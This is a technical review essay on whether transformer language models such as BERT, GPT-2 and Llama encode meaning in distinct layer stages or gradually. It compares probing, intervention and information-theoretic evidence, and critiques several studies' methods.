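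The units of the measurements may affect the boundary score more than the weights do. GPT-2's attention span grows by about 2 tokens per layer on average, which adds roughly 0.8 to the score. A probe whose accuracy improves by ten percentage points adds only 0.02 if its task weight is 1. Unless the program first converts the measurements to a common scale, which the published algorithm doesn't do, the boundaries mostly reflect changes in attention span, and the probes for topic or parts of speech hardly affect them.

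### Attention, mutual information and probes

In reply to the worry about relying on a single score, Zhang and Dong report that they find the same boundaries using attention, mutual information and probing. Such agreement would be good evidence, because a jump that appears by chance in one measurement is unlikely to appear at the same layer in the other two.

The best support comes from GPT-2's hidden states. Zhang and Dong compared layers using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It jumps from 9.1 to 19.6 between layers 2 and 3, and from 6.7 to 17.9 between layers 8 and 9. These jumps fall exactly at the reported boundaries, and anyone who argues that layers change gradually has to explain them. However, they don't show what kind of content changes. Any large update that a layer adds to the vectors could cause them, including one unrelated to sentences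 or topics.

The attention results are weaker evidence for distinct stages. In GPT-2 the average span rises from 12.5 tokens at layer 0 to 36.2 at layer 12. Zhang and Dong call spans under 15 local, those from 15 to 30 intermediate and those above 30 global, but a steadily rising curve would cross the same thresholds. They describe the rise in BERT and RoBERTa as smooth. They also cite a rank correlation between span and depth of above 0.85 in every model. This shows that span tends to grow with depth, but the correlation would be just as high for a straight line. The evenness of attention is another possible signal, but in GPT-2 it drops sharply at layer 7, in the middle of the intermediate stage.

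For mutual information, they report that BERT's layers form three blocks, with values about 40% higher within blocks than between them. But neighbouring layers resemble each other by construction, so almost any division into consecutive blocks will give higher values inside the blocks. If mutual information fell by 6.4% of its starting value for each layer of distance, with no boundary anywhere, values would still be 40% higher within BERT's three blocks than between them. A better test would compare the reported blocks with every other way of dividing the same 13 vectors into three consecutive blocks.

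The probe scores bear most directly on the claim about content. BERT's scores follow the pattern that stages predict. Its F1 score on local tasks rises from 0.18 to 0.77 over layers 0 to 4, its scores on intermediate tasks peak in layers 5 to 8, and its accuracy on global tasks exceeds 0.82 in layers 9 to 12. GPT-2 doesn't fit this pattern well. Its local score is about 0.99, but its global accuracy is only about 0.53, which Zhang and Dong attribute to how decoders are trained. If so, GPT-2's top four layers belong to a "global" stage in which global content is hard to decode.

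BERT's low starting score is also surprising. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes on 25 models, including BERT and GPT-2, to predict properties of single words in up to six languages. Linear probes predicted a word's inflection, such as tense or number, with an accuracy between about 0.9 and 1.0 at nearly every layer. Inflection and part of speech are different tasks, but both are local in Zhang and Dong's sense, and the inflection scores show neither an early rise nor a later decline. The results for word identity fit the stage view more closely. Probes predicted a word's dictionary form from the early layers with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0, and linear probes did steadily worse in higher layers. In DeBERTa-v3-large the score fell from 0.9 to 0.3. Small neural networks lost less accuracy than linear probes, so some of the information remained in a form that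 linear probes could not extract.

Another problem is that Zhang and Dong decided in advance which tasks were local, intermediate and global. A high topic score in layers 9 to 12 is evidence that those layers are "global" only if identifying the topic requires a global reading, but a text's individual words often reveal its topic. Zhang and Dong report no score for a classifier given only the words. They also list a text's overall sentiment as global when they introduce the theory, but put sentiment among the local features in the experiments.

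### Changing the hidden states at each stage

Content that a probe can decode may not affect what a model does, so Zhang and Dong also altered the hidden states in one stage at a time by adding a fixed vector, scaling the states, or adding random noise. They also modified attention directly. For each intervention, they measured six properties of the output and repeated the experiment 30 times. The table shows every significant effect in GPT-2 as a median percentage change. The median change in coherence was zero, so the table instead gives Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares how often altered texts score above and below unaltered ones. Where a cell has several numbers, they come from different kinds of intervention.

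| Property of the output | Local layers | Intermediate layers | Global layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words | +7.3, +5.6 | +6.6, +5.8, +4.6 | +7.4, +6.8 |
| Number of sentences | none | +25 | none |
| Mean sentence length | none | −19 | none |
| Depth of the syntax tree | none | −11, −11 | none |
| Sentiment | −72 | −80 | none |
| Coherence (Cliff's delta) | −0.18, −0.18 | none | −0.24 |

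Zhang and Dong conclude that local layers control word choice, intermediate layers control sentence structure and global layers control discourse. The claim about intermediate layers has support, since only changes to those layers significantly affected the number, length and complexity of sentences. But the effects are small, with a Cliff's delta between 0.19 and 0.27 in absolute value, and the other layers may also have effects that did not reach significance.

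The evidence for the claims about word choice and discourse is weaker. The interventions increased the variety of words by similar amounts wherever they were applied, and both enlarging and shrinking the hidden states increased it. This looks like a general effect of disturbing the model. Coherence fell after changes to the local layers as well as the global ones. Changes to the local and intermediate layers reduced sentiment, but changes to the global layers did not. This supports the theory if sentiment is local and counts against it if sentiment is global.

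The interventions on the other two models add little evidence. In BERT, which isn't designed to write text, they affected only the number of sentences, and the median change was zero. In XLM-R, a multilingual encoder that does not appear in the table of boundaries, they affected only sentiment, but did so at all three stages. Zhang and Dong report no interventions for RoBERTa or T5.

The study mainly aimed to learn mappings from global states to intermediate ones and from intermediate to local ones. Even with all the training terms for alignment switched off, the distances between texts at one stage closely tracked the distances at the next. The distance correlations (maximum 1) were 0.97 and 0.91 in GPT-2 and 0.87 and 0.82 in BERT. Neighbouring stages therefore arrange texts in much the same way, which is hard to reconcile with the stages having sharply distinct roles.

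### The theorem and the model sizes

Zhang and Dong also state as a theorem that deep transformers have two layers, l₁ and l₂, such that the layers up to l₁ mainly encode local semantics, those after l₁ up to l₂ intermediate semantics, and the rest global semantics. In the appendix with the proofs, they list the same statement as an assumption. The other theorems build on it, so they aren't evidence for it and show at most what would follow if the stages existed.

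Their geometric description is inconsistent. They treat each stage's hidden states as a manifold, a smooth surface that may have many dimensions, and say that the local manifold lies inside the intermediate one, which lies inside the global one. They also say that the local manifold has the most dimensions and the global one the fewest. These statements can't both be true, because a manifold can't lie inside one with fewer dimensions, just as a plane can't lie inside a line.

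It is also unclear which models Zhang and Dong tested. They list GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, BERT with 340 million and RoBERTa with 355 million. At those sizes, GPT-2 has 48 layers and BERT has 24, according to Li and Subramani, and RoBERTa has 24, according to Teo and Nguyen. But all the boundaries Zhang and Dong report for these models assume 12 layers, which matches the small versions, with 110 to 125 million parameters. They probably ran the small models and copied the sizes of the large ones. If they did use the large GPT-2, its "global" stage would start less than a fifth of the way up, and their stages would not cover the last 36 layers.

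### Onset layers in newer models

Studies from 2026 tend to report an onset, a single layer at which some kind of content becomes decodable, which is a more modest claim than three stages. Raimondi and Gabbrielli define the "Cognitive Separability Onset" as the layer where probes first reach 90% accuracy on the difficulty level of exam questions. They compare their four models at layer 5, six layers before Gemma reaches its onset.

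They support the onset with a measurement that needs no probe. At each layer, they average the hidden states of all questions at each difficulty level and measure the distance between the averages of neighbouring levels. In Llama, the distances are small at first, rise sharply from about layer 5 and keep growing to the end. This check is useful but inconclusive, because a hidden state is a running sum of updates. The vectors can therefore get longer with depth, which would increase all distances, including those between questions of the same level. Dividing by the spread within each level would rule this out. The continued growth also suggests that the levels separate over many layers rather than all at once at layer 5.

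Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a much sharper change in *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*. They studied Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio, two 28-layer models that respond to speech. One set of probes predicted the speaker's age group, gender or emotion, and another predicted what a spoken command asked for, such as turning a light on. With layers counted from 0, the scores on commands stay low through layer 6, rise steeply at layer 7 and decline from layer 15. The scores on the speaker's traits are high through layer 6, drop at layer 7 and keep falling.

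Yang and colleagues therefore call layers 0 to 6 paralinguistic, meaning that they carry the manner of speaking, and layers 7 to 14 semantic. This is some of the strongest evidence for stages, because the shift from one kind of content to the other occurs at the same layer in both models, and the test commands never repeat the wording of the training commands. In a comparison that uses no probes, the gap in similarity between recordings with the same command and recordings with opposite commands also jumps at layer 7 and remains high until layer 14.

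Whether the new content is semantic is less certain. Opposite commands like "activate" and "deactivate" differ in a word, so a layer that only recognises words could tell them apart. The change at layer 7 may be where the model turns sound into something like text, before it represents the meaning of sentences. A probe for the identity of individual words would help test this.

Yang and colleagues then tested their stages by training some layers while freezing the rest. The models had to adapt their answers to the speaker, for instance by advising a child to ask an adult for help. Scores run from −1 to 1.

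| Trained layers | Qwen2.5-Omni: age, gender, emotion | Kimi-Audio: age, gender, emotion |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 0.93, 0.95, 0.35 | 0.92, 0.88, 0.46 |
| 7–14 | 0.93, 0.93, 0.37 | 0.70, 0.71, 0.31 |
| 0–14 | 0.96, 0.95, 0.46 | 0.92, 0.97, 0.62 |
| 15–27 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.02 | 0.03, 0.02, 0.02 |

Training the first 15 layers works far better than training the last 13, so the change around layer 15 seems to matter. The evidence for a boundary at layer 7 is weaker. In Qwen2.5-Omni, training the layers on either side of it works about equally well. In Kimi-Audio, training layers 0 to 6 works better than training the supposedly semantic layers on all three traits. But training an early layer changes the input to every later layer, so success with layers 0 to 6 does not show that the relevant processing happens there.

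### How later studies use the stage labels

Once researchers have labelled layers as syntactic or semantic, others use the labels to explain new results. Teo and Nguyen did so with their fine-tuning method, in which each layer also runs one other layer of the same model, chosen by a small router. They compared the router's choices with their probe results. For judging whether sentences are grammatical, the router chose later layers more often, although under the stage view the syntactic middle layers should matter more. They attributed this to later layers holding information that grammar needs, such as tense. For deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, the router chose middle layers more often, and they suggested that questions require more syntax. Explanations like these could fit almost any choice of layers, so the router's choices don't test the labels.

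Researchers have also applied the labels to quite different models. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, compared naming errors in people and in LLaVA, a 40-layer model that takes both images and text. They damaged LLaVA one layer at a time by adding noise to its weights, had it name 175 pictures, and compared its results with those of 88 people who had aphasia, a loss of language ability, after a stroke. The pictures that were difficult for LLaVA and for the patients matched best when the damage was at layer 22, with a rank correlation of 0.51.

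Yang and colleagues call layer 22 a semantic processing layer. They base this on two 2019 probing studies, one by Tenney and colleagues and one by Hewitt and Manning, and on a 2020 review of BERT research by Rogers and colleagues. But BERT is a text-only encoder with 12 or 24 layers, and none of these sources identifies a semantic layer in LLaVA. Hewitt and Manning's study is also an odd choice because they recovered syntax trees from hidden states. The experiment on LLaVA is a more direct test because Yang and colleagues also compared the model with the patients separately for each type of error. For semantic errors, such as saying "dog" for "cat", the match was closest at layer 35.

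## The view that meaning builds up gradually across layers

Other researchers accept that grammar tends to become decodable before meaning, but see no boundary between the two. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of research on syntax in language models, describes "a gradual and overlapping transformation of representations across depth". It contrasts this with the strict pipeline it attributes to Jawahar and colleagues.

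Older text-analysis software ran a fixed series of programs, called a "pipeline". One program tagged parts of speech, the next worked out the sentence structure, and later ones found names, semantic roles and coreference. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, found roughly the same sequence in BERT's layers. Their results on semantic tasks support gradual build-up better than stages, though later work often cites the study only for the sequence.

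### Two ways to place a task in BERT

Tenney had also led the work on the edge-probing suite, and the new study applied its eight tasks to BERT-base, with 12 layers, and BERT-large, with 24. Four of the tasks are entity types, semantic roles, coreference and the relation between two phrases. The other four are:

- Parts of speech, such as noun or verb.
- Constituents: what kind of phrase a group of words forms, such as a noun phrase.
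- Dependencies: the grammatical link between two words, such as a verb and its subject.
- Semantic proto-roles: properties of a participant in an event, such as whether it acted on purpose or changed as a result.

The first measure uses one probe per task, and this probe receives a weighted mixture of all the layers:

h = γ Σ sₗ·hₗ

The weights sₗ are positive and sum to one, and γ rescales the weighted sum. The weights are learned with the probe, so the probe relies heavily on layers with large weights. The centre of gravity, Σ ℓ·sₗ, is the average layer under these weights. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* that the weights also depend on the length of each layer's vectors, since short vectors need a larger weight to have the same effect.

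The second measure uses a series of classifiers. Classifier Pₗ can draw on layers 0 to ℓ, so each classifier has one more layer available than the one before. The differential score is the improvement that the extra layer brings, and the expected layer is the average layer weighted by these improvements:

Δₗ = Score(Pₗ) − Score(Pₗ₋₁)

expected layer = Σ ℓ·Δₗ / Σ Δₗ

Unlike the accuracy-weighted mean, this average doesn't give weight to a layer merely because a probe can do better than zero there. The following invented scores come from a model with four layers:

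| Layers available | 0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–3 | 0–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar task | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Semantic task | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

The grammar score improves by 0.15 at layer 2 and again at layer 3, so its expected layer is (2 × 0.15 + 3 × 0.15) / 0.30 = 2.5. The semantic score improves by 0.08 at each of the four layers, so its expected layer is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) × 0.08 / 0.32 = 2.5. The expected layers are the same even though the grammar score improves at only two layers and the semantic score improves at all four.

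Tenney and colleagues therefore also measured how concentrated the improvements are, using the KL divergence between the distribution of improvements and an even one. In the example, this divergence is 0 for the semantic task and about 0.69 for the grammar task. They did the same for the mixing weights.

### Syntax concentrates and semantics spreads

In BERT-large, the two averages come out as follows:

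| Task | Expected layer | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 3.4 | 11.7 |
| Constituents | 3.8 | 13.1 |
| Entity types | 4.6 | 13.2 |
| Dependencies | 5.7 | 13.8 |
| Semantic roles | 6.5 | 13.6 |
| Relations | 9.4 | 12.8 |
| Coreference | 9.5 | 15.8 |
| Proto-roles | 9.9 | 12.7 |

The expected layers put the tasks in the well-known order of parts of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference, and BERT-base has roughly the same order. The centres of gravity also give this order for these five tasks, except for a very small reversal between dependencies and semantic roles.

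The two measures place the same task at different layers, though. Coreference has an expected layer of 9.5 but a centre of gravity of 15.8. Tenney and colleagues found that the largest improvements generally came in layers 1 to 7, whereas the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. They suggest that shallow cues are enough for many examples, so the early layers account for most of the score and only harder examples need the later ones. If so, the expected layer mainly reflects easy examples, while the mixing weights tend to be higher for layers that help with hard ones.

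"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" reports that syntactic tasks concentrate on a few layers, while semantic information generally spreads across the network. This is its most important result for the question of boundaries. For relations and proto-roles, the mixing weights were close to uniform, and the harder examples became solvable gradually over nearly all layers. Equal weights on BERT-large's 25 vectors would give a centre of gravity (the average layer, weighted by the mixing weights) of 12.0. This explains why relations and proto-roles, at 12.8 and 12.7, have lower centres of gravity than constituents, even though they are semantic tasks. Their centres reflect nearly equal weights and don't show where the content is located.

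It also explains why the apparent gap in the first column, between semantic roles at 6.5 and relations at 9.4, isn't a boundary. If a task keeps improving through the whole network, its expected layer will fall somewhere in the middle, and a researcher who saw only the averages could mistake this for a new stage.

Tenney and colleagues leave open why semantic information is spread across layers. BERT may have trouble representing the right abstractions, or semantic information may be inherently harder to localise. The tasks could also be responsible. The relation task ranges from sentences in which one word gives the answer away to sentences that require the whole context, and mixing cases that become solvable at different layers produces a gradual curve. Entity typing shows a similar pattern, in which many examples were solvable at layer 1 and the rest became solvable in a long tail over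 later layers.

Papers that cite the study usually leave this out. Kunz and Kuhlmann, for example, summarise it as showing that the most predictive layers follow the order of a classical pipeline.

### A later label changes an earlier one

The order also holds only on average. Tenney and colleagues followed the classifiers' predictions through the layers of BERT-base for individual sentences chosen for their ambiguity. One begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", where "smoked" is slang for beating an opponent easily.

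In the lowest layers, the entity classifiers label "toronto" as a place. By layer 2 or 3, the semantic-role classifiers label it as the thing being smoked. Over layers 3 to 7, the entity label changes to an organisation, which is correct because the sentence is about a sports team. The correct role therefore appears before the correct entity type here, although on average entity types become decodable before semantic roles.

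In the second example, "china today" is the name of a television network that blacked out an interview. The classifiers first label "today" as a common noun and a date. The part-of-speech label changes to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity label changes to organisation in layers 4 and 5. In layers 6 to 9, the role classifiers start to label "today" as the one doing the blacking out. These changes follow the pipeline's order, but the early labels are provisional.

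Tenney and colleagues conclude that BERT can use higher-level information to revise lower-level decisions, and often does. Their examples are consistent with this, but show only that one label changed after another. The role might have helped to correct the entity type, or information from "playoffs" might have affected the two labels at different layers. An experiment that altered the role information and checked whether the entity label still changed could distinguish these explanations.

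Either explanation raises the same problem for the idea that layers work in separate stages. If layers 1 to 4 settled grammar and simple word properties, the type of "toronto" would not still be changing at layer 7.

### What each layer adds

Kunz and Kuhlmann took the idea of improvements further. For them, a property belongs where its information first emerges, because in a real pipeline a part-of-speech tagger belongs where it adds the tags, however long later programs keep them. They measure the gain at layer ℓ like this:

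gainₗ = Acc([hₗ; hₗ₋₁]) − Acc(hₗ₋₁)

The brackets mean that the probe receives the two vectors joined end to end. Subtracting one layer's accuracy from the next layer's would understate the new information if the later layer also lost some old information. Negative gains are set to zero, and each gain is divided by the total to give each layer's share.

In two of the four grammar tasks, the probe predicts a word's part of speech. One task uses words that have their usual tag, and the other uses words that have a rarer one. In the remaining two tasks, the probe finds a word's syntactic parent (the word it depends on) or its grandparent (the parent's parent). The table shows the share of the total gain that occurs in the first layers, averaged over the seven BERT models.

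| Task | Layer 1 | Layers 1–2 | Layers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual part of speech | 24% | 54% | 76% |
| Rarer part of speech | 35% | 62% | 77% |
| Parent | 20% | 47% | 67% |
| Grandparent | 16% | 40% | 61% |

If all 12 layers contributed equally, the first three would account for 25% of the total. In English BERT, accuracy on the grandparent task peaks at layer 6, but layer 1 adds the most accuracy.

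These early gains are evidence against a boundary in the middle layers, but they don't support an even build-up either. Most of the gain comes as soon as attention makes context available, and Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that the most useful features are surprisingly shallow. However, they tested only grammar. In BERT-large, results on relations and proto-roles kept improving into much higher layers, so the early gains on parts of speech may not hold for tasks that test meaning.

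The expected order of tasks also became less clear. Kunz and Kuhlmann expected rarer tags to emerge later than usual ones because rarer tags depend more on context. On average, accuracy peaked later for rarer tags (layer 6.1 versus 3.6), but the largest gain came earlier (layer 1.3 versus 2.1). This is probably because a probe can already predict usual tags well from layer 0, which leaves only small gains for later layers. Based on each layer's share of the gain, parents came before grandparents, as expected, though not in every model. Layer 1's share of the gain on usual tags ranged from 44% in Finnish to zero in German and Turkish.

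The method assumes that information stays once it has arrived. Kunz and Kuhlmann acknowledge that the gains would mean less if information strongly oscillated between layers. If a property stopped being decodable at layer 5 and became decodable again at layer 9, their measure would count its return as new information, because it compares each layer only with the one before. Tenney and colleagues' cumulative classifiers instead have access to every earlier layer, so their scores should hardly fall when a later layer makes something harder to decode. The resulting curve will look like steady build-up even if separate probes at each layer would show a dip.

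### The dip in the middle layers

Probes on recent models do show such dips. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan and colleagues examined Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, both pretrained and after further training to follow instructions. They also tested two embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, which are trained to place texts with similar meanings close together.

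To measure how much of the wording remained decodable, they trained a linear probe at each layer to predict which token a hidden state belonged to. The probe transformed the hidden state and compared the result with every token's layer-0 vector. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest point around the middle of the network, partly recovered, and dropped again near the end.

To measure meaning, they ran each layer's vectors through MTEB, a benchmark for text embeddings with tasks such as sorting customer questions by topic and finding relevant documents. They also used sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that copies most of the original's words but means something else. In one set, the original describes a motorcycle parked inside a building, and the distractor describes one parked outside. A layer succeeds if its vectors for the original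 and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor, so a layer whose vectors mainly reflect shared words will fail.

The results differ between tasks and between ways of pooling:

| Test | Vector used | Course through the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Token identity | each token's own | falls, then partly recovers |
| Word senses (Gemma 3 12B) | each token's own | falls, then partly recovers |
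| Paraphrase against distractor | average of all tokens | often dips, then recovers |
| Paraphrase against distractor | last token | stays flat or rises slowly |
| Classification, retrieval, similarity (pretrained and instruction-tuned models) | average of all tokens | dips, then recovers |
| Classification, retrieval, similarity (embedding models) | last token | stays flat or rises slowly, then rises sharply |
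| Reranking search results | as above | stays flat throughout |
| Clustering | as above | rises unevenly |

Rizwan and colleagues place the dip at a relative depth of about 0.4 to 0.6. Averaging the tokens generally worked better than using the last token, especially on the sentences about facts, but it gave the clearer dip. Changing the instructions at the start of the input hardly affected the averaged results. The last-token results varied more, particularly in the upper half of the network.

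The effects of pooling and training are hard to separate in the MTEB results, because the embedding models used the last token and the other models used the average. The flat middle section in embedding models could come from their training, but the last-token curves on the paraphrase test are similarly flat in models without that training. Batra and colleagues also found a large pooling effect, with the best layer coming early in 61.1% of runs that averaged tokens and late in 66.8% of runs that used the special starting token.

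The probe for word senses doesn't use pooling, and its scores dip too, so pooling can't explain every dip. The later layers also did no better on word senses than the earlier ones, which doesn't fit well with the view that meaning settles in the upper layers. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that token vectors near the top mostly reflect the whole text rather than the individual word.

Compression may cause the dip. In the middle layers, a prompt's token vectors tend to vary along only a few directions, which could make them harder for a linear probe to separate. But KaLM, which lets every token attend to every other, had a similar dip even though its vectors were compressed by roughly the same amount at all depths.

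The dip isn't universal either. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict what kind of task a program solves. In CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, the probes scored highest at a relative depth of about 0.5 to 0.6, where Rizwan and colleagues found weak semantic performance. Accuracy also does not always build up with depth. In *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally* (2026), probe accuracy in Llama-3.2-1B rises sharply in the early to middle layers and then stays level, but in Gemma-3-1B it starts at its highest point and falls steadily to chance.

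### Relations that fade and return in an 80-layer Llama

The 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B shows a different kind of dip. In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) gave this model and the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B very short texts such as "A church and organ". He then used classifiers to predict properties of single objects (such as whether an apple is edible), relations between two objects (such as whether a church and an organ are related), and whether an analogy between four objects was valid.

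The small model's results fit the gradual view well. Properties of single objects were most decodable in layers 2 to 7, relations in layers 8 to 12, and analogies in layers 10 to 15. The ranges for relations and analogies overlap, and accuracy falls gradually after each peak. But grammar did not reliably come first, since the difference between simple and perfect tense grew more decodable until layer 14, about as late as the analogies.

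In the large model, relations and analogies had two peaks, one at layers 12 to 16 and another at layers 25 to 33, with a clear dip between them. The pattern appeared in all four of Bogdan's experiments on short relations and analogies with this model, but not for properties of single objects. It was clearer in what attention and the MLP add to the hidden state than in the hidden state itself. This makes sense because the hidden state is a running sum, which can keep information about a relation even when new updates carry little of it.

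The dip comes at a relative depth of about 0.2 to 0.3, well before the one that Rizwan and colleagues found. The two dips therefore probably don't mark the same transition, although the studies are hard to compare directly because they used different models and tasks.

Bogdan then put about 100 words of unrelated filler after the short text and trained classifiers on the last word of the filler. The classifiers could still detect whether the objects in the first sentence were related, but mostly from deeper layers. In the large model, this information about the earlier text became easier to decode during the dip, and its decodability peaked around the same layers as the second peak. Bogdan speculates that the model may have two hierarchies, one for short passages and another for the wider context that builds on the first. Alternatively, the model may gather information from the wider context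 during the dip and use it to update its earlier representation of the relation.

The filler experiment also shows that information in a deep layer needn't be abstract. Whether two objects are related is just as simple a fact after 100 words of filler, so it moves to deeper layers because the information has to travel further through the text. A researcher who found this information only in the deep layers could wrongly conclude that those layers specialise in complex meaning.

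After the second peak, the amount of this information in attention outputs alternately rose and fell from one layer to the next in roughly layers 40 to 70. The same layers tended to be high or low across experiments, so the pattern is unlikely to be pure noise. A rule that looks for the steepest step in attention outputs would find many steep steps in these layers.

### What remains of a single transition

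The simplest version of the stage view predicts a single transition, where information about words falls as information about meaning rises. Yang and colleagues' audio models come close to this at layer 7, where information about the speaker falls and information about the command rises. Rizwan and colleagues instead found that token identity and semantic performance are both weak in the middle layers and recover later, while Li and Subramani found that word identity fades with depth but inflection stays decodable throughout.

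Probe accuracy that peaks at two different layers is also a problem for the claim that there is a single transition. If probes decode relations well at layer 14, less well at layer 20 and well again at layer 30, the layer where the model starts to represent relations depends on which rise the researcher counts as the start.

A defender of stages can answer that the extra rises and falls are also stages. Rizwan and colleagues call the middle layers a transitional regime, in which the model suppresses the wording before it has fully organised the meaning. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but a defender who adopts it gives up the claim of a single boundary. It is also hard to test unless the defender predicts the number of stages in advance, since any curve can be divided at its turning points.

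A better reply is that averaging can make abrupt changes look gradual. Suppose a 12-layer model processes 120 sentences, and the meaning of each becomes decodable at a single layer. If ten sentences make the jump at each layer, average accuracy rises in 12 equal steps of about eight points. The labels in the "toronto" example do change within a few layers, so part of the gradual rise in BERT may come from averaging. But the jumps then occur at different layers for different sentences, so they do not divide the network into stages. A defender of a boundary shared by all sentences would have to show that the jumps cluster around one layer. Tenney and colleagues' results for relations and proto-roles make that unlikely for those two tasks in BERT.

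The defender can also question the dips. With last-token vectors, scores on the paraphrase test stay flat through the middle layers and improve mainly in the later ones. This looks more like one late step than a fall and a recovery. Rizwan and colleagues didn't test whether a step or a smooth rise fits these curves better, so a late boundary remains possible.

When probing accuracy dips and then recovers in later layers, the dip must reflect a change in how the information is stored or which tokens hold it. The information cannot have been lost, because later layers cannot add information about the input.

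## The view that probe scores cannot locate meaning

Later layers cannot add information about a text, so a rising probe curve does not show where the model acquires meaning. Some researchers conclude from this that probe scores cannot locate meaning at all. Others reach a similar conclusion because the probe itself learns, so part of its score may come from what it has memorised.

### Why no layer can add information

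Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information. For a label T and hidden states R, this is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the hidden states, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With two equally common labels, H(T) is 1 bit. If the hidden states determine the label, H(T | R) is 0 bits, so they carry 1 bit of information about the label.

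Their argument, applied to layers, has four steps:

1. A frozen model is a fixed function. It computes all the hidden states of layer ℓ+1 from those of layer ℓ and from nothing else.
2. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, applying a fixed function to data can preserve or destroy information about a label but cannot add any.
3. The text therefore holds at least as much information about the label as layer 0, layer 0 at least as much as layer 1, and so on to the top.
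4. If different texts always produce different hidden states, one could in principle work back from any layer to the text. Then nothing is lost either, and every layer holds exactly as much information as the text.

If all four steps hold, a plot of mutual information against layer number is a flat line, which has no boundary anywhere.

The fourth step assumes that different sentences get different vectors. Pimentel and colleagues consider this assumption mild, because there are far more possible vectors than sentences and a coincidence would be extremely unlikely. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves it for standard decoders. With probability one over the random starting weights, two different prompts give different vectors for the last token, and training by gradient descent preserves this. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared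 the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical at any layer they tested, including layer 1. Their algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, without error, from GPT-2 Small's hidden states at one layer. They conclude that a probe's failure never means that the information is missing.

A probe usually reads a single token, so a score that rises across layers can mean either that attention has brought information into that token or that the information has become easier to read. According to the result for decoders, the last token's vector holds only that token at layer 0 but identifies the entire prompt from layer 1 on. Strictly speaking, then, all the information arrives in the first layer, and any later rise means that it has become easier to read.

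This strict sense is far from what a probe can exploit. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two most similar prompts in the test had vectors only 0.001 apart at layer 1, compared with 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last. An exact search can detect a difference of 0.001, but a classifier trained on a few thousand examples will probably miss it.

### What this implies for probe curves

A probe's average loss, measured in bits, is the uncertainty that truly remains plus a shortfall, which is zero only if the probe predicts the exact probabilities:

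loss at layer ℓ = H(T | Rₗ) + shortfallₗ

If every layer holds the same information, all the differences between layers come from the probe's shortfall, and an abrupt step in the curve is an abrupt change in that shortfall. Pimentel and colleagues favour the most powerful probe available because it has the smallest shortfall. They argue that information theory gives no basis for distinguishing between hidden states that encode grammar and a probe that "just learned the task".

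Their experiments show how hard it is to reach the theoretical quantity. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which provides context-free word vectors, in eleven languages. For each estimate they trained 50 neural-network probes and kept the best. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits. With fastText, 0.39 bits remain, and with BERT, 0.23 remain, so context contributes only 0.16 bits. For the grammatical link between two words, BERT's lead over fastText was also largest in English, at 0.55 bits out of an initial uncertainty of 4.48.

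In six of the eleven languages, BERT's vectors predicted parts of speech less well than fastText's. In Turkish, BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty and fastText only 0.23. BERT's vectors can't actually contain less information about parts of speech, since its vector for a word in context also identifies the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the apparent losses to limited training data. Even powerful probes therefore measure something other than mutual information, and nobody has managed to plot the quantity that the argument says stays constant across layers.

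### Usable information can rise with depth

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply the main reply. They consider an intercepted message in code. It holds as much information about the enemy's plans as the decoded text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decode it. For any real reader, decoding makes the message far more informative. They therefore define information relative to a set V of permitted predictors:

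I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve when it sees X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without seeing X. The difference, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X), is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function, and the information a linear probe can use if V contains only linear classifiers. Processing X can create usable information, so the data-processing inequality does not apply to this measure when V is restricted in this way.

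In the earlier case, "bank" is financial whenever its two numbers have the same sign. If the four combinations of signs are equally common, the vector holds 1 bit about the sense, and a small neural network can use all of it while a linear probe can use none. If the next layer writes the product of the two numbers into a third position, a linear probe can also use the whole bit, because the product is positive for finance and negative for a river. The linear probe's curve then jumps from 0 to 1 between these layers, while the neural network's curve stays flat. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which a representation that encodes a label in a highly nonlinear form can hold a lot of information but little that is linearly usable.

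Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the theorem of Pimentel and colleagues but draw the opposite lesson from it. They argue that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing, because mutual information is the same for an encrypted document and its plain text. In their view, the useful work a model does is to make properties accessible.

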